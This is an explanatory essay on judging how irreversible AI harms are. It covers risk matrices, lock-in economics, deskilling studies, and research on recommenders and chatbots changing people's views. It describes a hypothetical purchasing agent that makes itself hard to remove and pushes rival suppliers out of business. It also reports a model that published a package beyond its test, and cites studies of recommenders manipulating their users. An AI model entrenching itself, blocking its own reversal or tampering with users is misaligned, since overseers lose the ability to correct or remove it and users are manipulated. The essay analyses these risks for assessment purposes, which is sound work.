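# Irreversibility and lock-in as measures of how severe AI harms are

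## What makes a harm irreversible, and why do long-running AI systems raise the question?

A harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the condition that came before it, or when restoring it would take so long or cost so much that nobody will. Most harms fall between this and a mistake that a clerk can fix in a minute, so reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can restore the earlier condition, and on who can do it.

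Environmental scientists have worked with the idea of irreversibility since at least the 1990s. It matters for AI because companies now give software agents a goal and let them pursue it through many steps, and those agents can alter other software, the firms they deal with and the habits of the people around them. Some of these changes may outlast the agent. How a risk assessment should weigh them is an open question. An assessor can rate and report reversibility as a separate measure of severity. But if the assessor has already counted how long a loss lasts as part of its size, a separate rating may count that duration twice.

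### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

Risk assessment means listing what could go wrong and rating each item by how likely it is and how bad it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk the same way. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, combines probability with the magnitude of the consequences.

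Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Magnitude is the size of the loss, measured either at one moment or as a total over time. If a fault costs a hospital $1,000 a day, that rate is its magnitude at any one moment. Its total magnitude is $7,000 if an engineer repairs it after a week and about $3.65 million if it runs for ten years.

The usual tool for combining likelihood and severity is a grid. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for defence projects, describes a risk matrix with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, each cut into bands (typically between three and eight). Every cell carries a class, which can determine how senior a manager must approve the risk. One of its examples comes from an older British defence standard, with A as the gravest class:

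| | Incredible | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | C | C | B | A | A | A |
| Critical | D | C | C | B | A | A |
| Marginal | D | D | C | C | B | A |
| Negligible | D | D | D | C | C | B |

Security researchers often use a smaller version. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. A likely nuisance (3 × 1) and an unlikely disaster (1 × 3) are therefore both rated medium.

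Neither grid has a row or column for reversibility. Two accidents with the same likelihood and severity band fall in the same cell, even if engineers can repair the damage from one within days and can never repair the damage from the other. The grid separates them only if the assessor puts the irreversible one in a worse severity band. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, instead scores risk by multiplying the other risk factors by irreversibility. Under this score, writing to many files in a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) ranks below deleting a few files that nobody can recover.

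The matrix also doesn't help anyone understand the total risk, the UK Ministry of Defence warns, because assessors enter safety issues one at a time. This limit will matter for AI agents. An assessor can even make a risk look smaller by "accident splitting", or dividing one issue into several accidents that each seem less serious.

### Reversibility and its neighbors

People use several words for lasting harms, often loosely. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that rely on these two terms and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of them.

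Persistence is how long a harm lasts if nobody acts to end it. A wrong digit in a patient's file may stay there for decades, but a clerk can correct it in a minute, so the error is very persistent but fully reversible. A bad cold is irreversible but not persistent, because no doctor can undo it and it is over in a week.

Irremediability, a term from human-rights work, is how hard it is to restore affected people to the enjoyment of their rights. The United Nations' guide for companies, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains it as "any limits on the ability to restore those affected" to a situation at least equivalent to the one before the harm. Judging a harm by whether people can be restored can give a different answer from judging it by whether equipment can be. If a hospital leaks its psychiatric records, engineers can restore the system within an hour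 by taking the file offline, but that doesn't help a patient whose employer has already read it. Under the guide, money counts only as far as it achieves restoration, so it might make up for the patient's lost wages but not for the loss of privacy.

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events. For example, clinics in a region might choose between two incompatible formats for medical scans by copying their neighbors. Whichever format the first few clinics happen to pick then spreads to the whole region. This is not necessarily harmful, since the two formats may be equally good and converting between them may be easy.

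Lock-in is a condition that persists because leaving it has become very difficult or impossible, even when something else would be better. The region with the scans is locked in if the rejected format turns out to be safer but no clinic can switch alone without losing the ability to send scans to neighboring clinics. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, defines lock-in more broadly, as any situation where historic developments determine or constrain a system's future. That definition is reasonable for describing energy systems but seems too broad for rating harms, because history constrains almost everything to some extent, including arrangements that people are glad to keep.

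### Restore what, by whom, at what cost, by when?

An invented case helps here. A hospital group gives an AI purchasing agent one instruction, to cut the group's costs over five years, and lets it place orders, write software and deal with suppliers. In the course of the job the agent does three things:

- (A) It places a wrong bulk order, for 40,000 surgical gowns when the hospitals needed 4,000.
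- (B) It rebuilds the ordering software around itself. Stock records move into a format that only the agent can read, approvals run through the agent, and the staff who knew the old procedure leave or forget it.
- (C) It concentrates orders for drip bags on the cheapest of three suppliers, until the two rivals lose too much business and close.

No malice is necessary for any of this. Every single order for drip bags may have gone to the cheapest seller on the day.

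The surplus gowns can easily be returned within a fortnight if someone phones the supplier and pays a restocking fee. But whether the agent's mistake can be reversed this way depends on the supplier's returns policy, which has nothing to do with the mistake itself.

In the software case, whether the change is reversible depends on what the hospitals have to restore. They probably can't recover the old procedure exactly, because part of it was known only to staff who have left. They can regain the ability to order supplies without the agent if they pay for a new system and perhaps a year of retraining. Most managers would accept that and call the change reversed, but an assessor who insists on the original condition would call it irreversible.

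Whether the supplier closures can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse them. A hospital group can't reopen another company's factory, but over several years investors might build a new one or a health ministry might subsidize one. The closures are therefore irreversible for the hospital group's purchasing office but reversible, though expensive, for the ministry. If the one remaining supplier runs short and a patient dies because treatment is unavailable, a new factory can restore competition but can't help that patient. A single event can therefore include both a reversible harm to a market and an irremediable harm to a person.

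The time allowed for recovery matters just as much, and climate scientists have defined it in more than one way. In the IPCC's current glossary, a changed state is irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". An earlier definition, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the damaged state.

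The IPCC's two definitions, which were not written for software, can classify the same harm differently because they compare recovery time with different periods. An agent might corrupt a database in one second, and a technician might need a day to repair it. The damage looks irreversible under the older definition, since recovery takes 86,400 times as long as the harm did, but it is reversible under the newer one if the time scale of interest is a month. The results swap for the drip-bag suppliers. If the market took four years to collapse and would take four to rebuild, the collapse is reversible under the older definition but irreversible under the newer one for a hospital that needs a second supplier within the year.

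The newer test suits fast software better, but it requires someone to choose a time scale and state that choice openly. Buhr and colleagues found that two of the most influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They call irreversibility relative when its meaning depends on such human time scales, and categorical when no reversal is possible, as with an extinct species. Most of what an AI agent might do to software or markets would be irreversible only in the relative sense.

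Both IPCC definitions also leave out human repair, since they refer to recovery through natural processes. This makes them closer to persistence than to reversibility as defined above. A corrupted database doesn't recover unless someone repairs it, so an assessment of AI harms has to consider who would repair the damage and whether they have the means.

The vagueness also has legal consequences. Under the AI Act, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident, but none of the 68 definitions in the European Commission's copy of the Act's definitions article covers the word "irreversible". It is therefore unclear whether a blackout that engineers end after three weeks would be irreversible. Without a formal measure of reversibility, an assessor can still record what would have to be restored to its earlier state,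 who would do the work, what it would cost and by what date it would be done.

### What long-running agents add

Any careless person can order too many gowns. The other two changes come more naturally to a system that works on one objective for years, and Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a way to describe such systems. They decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. Instead they list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

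- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

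Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching itself, so the user no longer specifies which papers are relevant. They distinguish agency from mere autonomy because many factory robots run without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

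The hospital's purchasing agent has a good deal of all four. It is also a persistent optimizer, a system that keeps choosing actions to advance one objective over a long period. Rebuilding the software and closing the rival suppliers are both environment-shaping, which means changing the conditions under which people or systems make later decisions. The agent shapes the software by design and the market as a side effect.

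Chan and colleagues argue that actions that may each seem inconsequential can add up to outcomes that are "destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". A risk matrix can miss this kind of harm because it rates harms one at a time. An assessor who rates each drip-bag order separately will put every one in the mildest class, and the closure of two factories will not appear on the grid.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a rent-setting algorithm that, according to a 2022 investigation, may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The example is a good illustration of how small decisions add up, though they say only that the algorithm "might have" had this effect. It is weaker support for "long-lasting, and hard to fix", because they don't discuss how long the increase lasted or what it would take to bring rents down. That part of the claim is plausible but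 needs other evidence. Their survey of deployed systems also dates from early 2023, when chaining GPT-4 calls together to complete a task was new, but the four characteristics don't depend on the survey.

### Why a long horizon favors durable changes

Suppose a change costs $c$ once and returns $r$ in every period from now on. Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the objective gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that a return two periods away has weight $\gamma^2$, and so on. Before subtracting its cost, the change is worth

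$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

and it pays whenever this sum exceeds $c$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the sum is $2r$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $100r$. A saving that arrives once, now, is worth $r$ in both cases. Patience therefore raises the value of durable changes and leaves the value of quick wins where it was, and a patient system can justify spending fifty times as much up front.

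By the same arithmetic, a system has a reason to make its changes hard to undo. Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance that somebody reverses the change. Later returns arrive only if the change is still in place, so the sum becomes $r/(1-0.9\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value drops from $100r$ to about $9r$, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it drops from $2r$ to about $1.8r$. Blocking the reversal is therefore worth roughly $91r$ to the patient system and less than $0.2r$ to the impatient one.

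The hospital agent has a fixed term rather than an endless future, but a longer horizon still favors lasting changes. Over sixty months with no discounting, a monthly saving of $r$ comes to $60r$. If rebuilding the software costs $30r$, an agent whose objective covers a single year should leave it alone, since it would recover only $12r$. The five-year agent should rebuild it early, because by month 55 only six months of savings remain. An assessor who waits for a track record before looking closely may therefore find the lasting changes already in place.

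A long horizon doesn't favor every lasting change, though. If closing the rival suppliers would raise drip-bag prices in year three, a five-year agent has a reason to keep them in business that a one-year agent lacks. But neither agent has a reason to avoid harms its objective leaves out, such as a price rise in year six or a patient's suffering in a shortage, because its instruction was only to cut costs within its term. Many lasting changes are also good. The same calculation of long-term costs can lead an agent to get the hospital roof insulated.

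This arithmetic describes an incentive and doesn't show that any deployed system acts on it. To do so, a system would need to have such actions available, find them, and pursue the objective its designers wrote down. Chan and colleagues point out that a system may do something completely different outside the setting in which it was trained. The closest support they offer concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media. They cite three studies for the claim that recommenders with long horizons have incentives to change users' preferences and beliefs to raise the metrics they optimize. They add that measuring this in a real recommender was still an open problem.

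## How do software and infrastructure built around an AI system become hard to remove?

A long horizon can give an AI system a reason to make its changes durable, but a system can also become hard to remove simply because people keep building on it.

### From a trial to a dependency

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing agent does nothing to protect its position. In its first month, it runs alongside the old ordering system, so a manager who dislikes it can switch it off the same day, and the hospitals lose little more than a month's subscription.

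Within a year, the hospitals have bought equipment and learned skills that are only useful with the agent. Warehouse scanners send data in its format, and clerks know how to word a request so that it orders the right item. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes this as the most common way for real technologies to lock in. People adopt something for good reasons, conditions change, and by then the users and the machinery around it have adapted to it. Two of the paper's examples are FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways. Training can discourage people from switching, just as equipment does. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that a physicist who has spent years mastering one set of methods has strong incentives to keep using it, even if a better one exists.

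Other systems then start to rely on the agent. The finance department's software reads its records to forecast spending, and the operating theaters' scheduler checks them before booking a surgery. Removing the agent now means changing those systems too, and the departments that run them may see no reason to pay for it. Railways face the same problem with track gauge. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, points out that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A railway that changes its gauge when its neighbors don't can no longer run trains onto their tracks.

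Finally, the hospitals lose the old way of working when they cancel the license for the previous ordering software and the people who could run it retire. Until then, leaving the agent was difficult, but the hospitals had something to fall back on. Now they have to build a replacement before they can switch the agent off, and they may have to keep the agent running in the meantime even if it is causing harm. This is probably the most important step for a risk assessment, because it determines how quickly anyone can stop the harm.

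The agent itself may not have changed. An assessor who tests only the agent could get the same results in year three as in month one, although the time needed to remove it has grown from an afternoon to perhaps a year.

### Increasing returns

These steps explain why one organization gets stuck. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how a whole population of users can end up with one technology. Its model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

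Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user picks whichever is worth more on arrival and keeps it. Arthur uses symbols, but the model is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a user who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8, and adds 1 to each for every person who has already adopted it. If $n_A$ people have adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, this user chooses A when

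$$8 + n_A > 10 + n_B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n_A - n_B > 2$$

In Arthur's model, once technology A is three adopters ahead of technology B, every new adopter chooses A, even those who prefer B, so A's lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement, calls this threshold "a point of no return".

Suppose the other half of the users have the opposite values, 10 for A and 8 for B. Then B takes over in the same way if it gets three ahead. Until one technology takes over, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. (At a lead of exactly two, some users are indifferent, and the figures here assume that they follow their own taste.) On average, one technology gets three ahead after only nine adopters. The chance that the first three users all prefer the same technology, and so decide the winner, is one in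 four. The winner depends on who happened to arrive early and has nothing to do with quality.

The cost of reversing the outcome also grows quickly. When A is three adopters ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 brings the next B-lover back to B, but when A is 103 ahead, it takes more than 101. This is why Arthur finds that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily change a locked-in technology. An estimate of reversibility therefore needs a date, since a change that is cheap to reverse this year may be very expensive to reverse two years later.

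Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out at some point. They also share it under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. His model assumes that users never abandon the technology they chose, so it explains why newcomers keep joining the leader but not why existing users can't leave. The scanners and forgotten procedures in the hospital example are two reasons they can't.

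### Which kinds of path dependence are harmful?

Nothing in the example with 8 and 10 makes A a worse technology than B. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that people often show that history matters and then conclude, without further evidence, that it led to a bad result. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any alternative.
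- Second-degree: the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made the choice.
- Third-degree: the outcome is worse, and a better one was feasible given what people knew, but they didn't bring it about.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that first- and second-degree path dependence are everywhere, and that only the third degree is a market failure. They think the third degree is rare because someone who knows that the neglected technology is better can usually profit from that knowledge. Their example uses a payoff table from Arthur's own article, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. B becomes the better choice only after more than thirty or fifty people adopt it, depending on whether early adopters share in the later gains. Arthur concludes that everyone picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that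 an owner of B could pay the first users to join and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that, with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

The historical examples are also weaker than they first seem. Some economists claimed that typists who switched from the QWERTY keyboard to a rival layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. If that were true, employers should have retrained their typists and kept the profit, but they didn't, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider the whole case "highly problematic". The other common example is the videotape format VHS, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still gives as a case of an inferior technology that won. But according to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony's rival format Betamax had the American market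 almost to itself for nearly two years, and VHS still overtook it within months of launching there because customers preferred its longer recording time.

This is a good argument against assuming that every early lead is dangerous, but it is weaker when nobody owns the better alternative. The hospitals' old ordering procedure has no owner who could pay them to go back, and the same is probably true of many manual procedures that AI agents replace.

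Liebowitz and Margolis, who want to know whether markets fail, count only third-degree path dependence as harm. A risk assessment should count the second degree as well, because severity depends on how bad a loss is, not on whether anyone could have foreseen it. If the agent's record format turns out to delay urgent deliveries, patients suffer from the delay whether or not it was predictable. Second-degree cases also include some of the least reversible harms, since they include arrangements that people regret but that would cost more to change than the change would be worth. First-degree path dependence shouldn't count, because it leaves nobody worse off.

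### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and the doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

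The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, still below the original 28.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

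This was an observational study, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 might explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent searching. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, though the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The two centers with the highest initial rates saw the largest drops, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to fall back by themselves. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

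Even if AI caused the whole drop, the study doesn't show whether the loss is reversible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI regularly when the study ended. To find out, someone has to take the AI away and check whether the doctors recover.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did this in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

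| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's performance once the AI was removed differed significantly from its performance before the AI was introduced. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues used different software and counted polyps by size, without laboratory confirmation that they were adenomas. Their estimate is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a drop from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the drop in Poland.

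*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal". The case that AI permanently damages trained doctors' skills is therefore currently weak.

But the Polish and Norwegian doctors had all learned to perform colonoscopies before they used AI. An organization can also lose a skill by no longer teaching it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen. Managers see plausible AI output and conclude that the AI has replaced the ability behind it, so they hire fewer beginners. The work still looks fine because experienced staff check it. The damage appears later, when those staff leave and nobody has learned to do their job.

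Rohde offers no new data and doesn't measure how often this happens. To show that people misjudge what AI contributes, he cites a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The misjudgment matters more here, because managers who overestimate an AI system are more likely to stop training people who could take over its work.

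If Rohde is right, this kind of loss would take much longer to reverse than the one Budzyń and colleagues measured. A doctor who has become careless might recover with some practice, but a hospital without trained doctors has to train or hire new ones, and the doctors in the Polish study had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

### Data centers, power and institutions

AI systems also depend on buildings, power supplies and the institutions that run them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment published by the German Informatics Society, argues that integrating AI into this infrastructure can cause "potentially irreversible" environmental harms beyond its direct use of electricity and water.

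They describe a cycle between institutions and technology. A few powerful companies, weak regulation and commercial pressure shape how AI develops. Path dependence and rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more use, then amplify the damage. One result they list is the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge, which resembles the hospitals' forgotten procedure on a much larger scale.

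The physical investments are large. Schön and colleagues cite a 2024 McKinsey estimate that worldwide data-center demand could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI using around 70% of capacity. Power stations built to meet that demand could operate for decades.

The assessment is fairly thin evidence of lock-in, though. It combines a literature review, whose sources one author selected, with six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. Schön and colleagues treat the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problems are. Their work gives good reasons to look for irreversible effects but doesn't show how much of the investment is hard to undo.

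Building a data center commits its owners to using a lot of computing power, but not to a particular AI system. They can replace one AI model with another without new walls or power lines, and they can run other kinds of software if demand for AI falls. The carbon dioxide from the power stations, however, stays in the atmosphere whatever the owners later do with the building.

Schön and colleagues recommend that developers and operators assess these risks before they release a model, deploy it widely or expand major infrastructure. Assessing them this early makes sense even if the evidence is incomplete, because plans are usually easiest to change before anyone has built anything.

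### Removing a system doesn't undo its effects

Some AI systems are easy to switch off but leave effects that are hard to undo. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that one of its models had published a software package (a bundle of code that people can install for use in their own programs) during a misconfigured test, and that the package had run on 15 outside systems.

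The developer can stop the model, but that doesn't remove code that has already left the test. The host of the package can delete it, which prevents new installations but doesn't repair systems on which it has already run. A shutdown button gives the developer no control over these outside systems, so their 15 owners each have to check for changes and reverse them.

Fifteen systems are few enough that someone could contact every owner. The number measures how far the package spread, not how much damage it did. A package that exposed private records on one system would do more damage than a package that changed nothing important on 15.

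The purchasing agent can present the opposite problem, since the hospitals may need a year to replace it but can return each wrong order within two weeks. An assessor who records a single figure for reversibility would have to choose between the two, so it makes sense to estimate the time to remove a system separately from the time to repair what it did.

### Can AI make replacement cheaper?

AI may well weaken lock-in. Organizations often keep old software because rewriting it is expensive, and AI can now do much of the rewriting. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described using AI to port it (rewrite it to work in a different language or environment). The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. If other projects can match a fraction of that speed, some software that looks permanent today will be replaceable.

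It is still one project, described by its creator, who knew the program unusually well. Fast work may also be unreliable, and Rohde warns that AI-written changes can pass local tests and still break compatibility with older software. This would be a particular problem for the hospitals, where the finance and surgery departments both rely on the agent's records.

Cheaper code makes a system easier to replace, but how much easier depends on the replacement's other costs. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm will keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Suppose the agent's software costs the hospitals $700,000 a year. A replacement would cost $500,000 a year to run, plus $300,000 a year to pay off the cost of switching. That totals $800,000 a year, so the hospitals keep the agent.

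Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing code by 80%. If code makes up $200,000 of the yearly switching cost, the replacement's total cost falls from $800,000 to $640,000, and the hospitals should switch. If code makes up only $100,000 and the rest goes to retraining staff and reconnecting other departments, the total falls to $720,000, and they should keep their current system. AI may cut some of those other costs too, but it can't get information from former staff who can no longer be reached.

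The hospitals might also use an AI system to write the replacement and another to maintain it. That would make it easier to leave any one AI supplier. But if no one on staff understands the new code, the hospitals still can't order supplies without AI.

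## Do changes that AI systems make to people's preferences and beliefs last?

The hospitals can build or buy new ordering software if they lose theirs, but nobody keeps a copy of what a person used to want or believe. When an AI system changes someone's mind, the change may fade, and researchers have begun to measure how fast. It is harder to say whether anyone should reverse a change that lasts, since the person may not want their old opinions back.

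### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

Social media companies often score their recommenders on engagement, such as how many posts people click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can predict clicks better by learning what people like, or by making its audience easier to predict. It might drive away users with unusual tastes, or shift the tastes of those who stay.

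Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that changes users' preferences. It shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume, based on studies of social media, that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click posts from their own side. They trained the recommender by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, here one point per click.

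The recommender settled on a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out posts to identify the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and simply showed posts to the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift.

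Showing right-wing posts to a left-wing user first increases total clicks only if the session is long enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten right-wing posts raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 60%. A recommender that shows 30 left-wing posts can expect 12 clicks. If the first ten posts are right-wing instead, it can expect 1 click from those and 12 from the remaining twenty, or 13 in total. In a session of only 20 posts, starting with the right-wing posts would bring 7 clicks instead of 8. The recommender therefore has an incentive to change the user when it can benefit from the change for long enough, and the same incentive favors durable changes to software and markets.

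The gain was small in the actual simulation too. A crude policy earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on tampering anyway. But the small gain also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling tampering out, at least in a setting as simple as this simulation.

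Training recommenders only on immediate rewards may not stop them from changing users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach in a small game where a learner plays against its own previous move. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and a basic version almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier scored better and were copied. In a toy news recommender, the same training method improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

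Krueger and colleagues' experiment with a toy recommender shows that an assessor can't rely on the time horizon a developer reports, because the training method may have selected for a longer one. The experiment doesn't show that real recommenders change people, because the researchers built users' changing interests into the simulation.

### Predicting the change before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies check for such changes before they deploy a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and clicked, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They judge the new recommender's choices by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random posts. Carroll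 and colleagues use the random posts as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

The test used simulated users. The table gives each recommender's total score, and higher is better. During training, the penalized version was also rewarded for choices that users would have liked under the two reference points.

| Judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
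| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random posts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its value to users, judged by their starting preferences, was slightly negative. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", though a company that depends on advertising might consider it substantial.

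These scores assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead used the model trained on records, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized recommender's score, measured by users' starting preferences, at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. An assessor using this model would have known which recommender was worse but underestimated how bad it was.

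All three papers are early work, and the researchers chose how the simulated users would react. None of them tests whether users change back after the recommender is switched off.

### What happened on real platforms

Later experiments on real platforms did switch feeds on and off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. They found no significant change in polarization.

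*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment that moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues but did not change which party they identified with. Users who moved to the chronological feed showed no comparable change, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

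This makes the Facebook result harder to interpret, because an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can't distinguish an algorithm that never changed anyone from one whose effects persist after it is turned off. Users' choices of which accounts to follow on X persist because most people have no reason to change them, but they are easy to reverse because unfollowing an account takes a second.

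Both experiments compare one feed with another, and a feed can shift opinions just because of the posts it promotes. Neither experiment shows that a recommender learned to change its users because this raised its score, so the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe is still a hypothesis about real platforms.

### How long does persuasion by a chatbot last?

Chatbots give a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation and ask them again months later.

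Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not shrunk two months later. Changes in political opinions faded more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained after one month.

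In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals once more.

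| Study | Persuader and topic | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | AI, conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | about all |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | AI, politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI, politics | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans, politics | 5–10 months | 5% |

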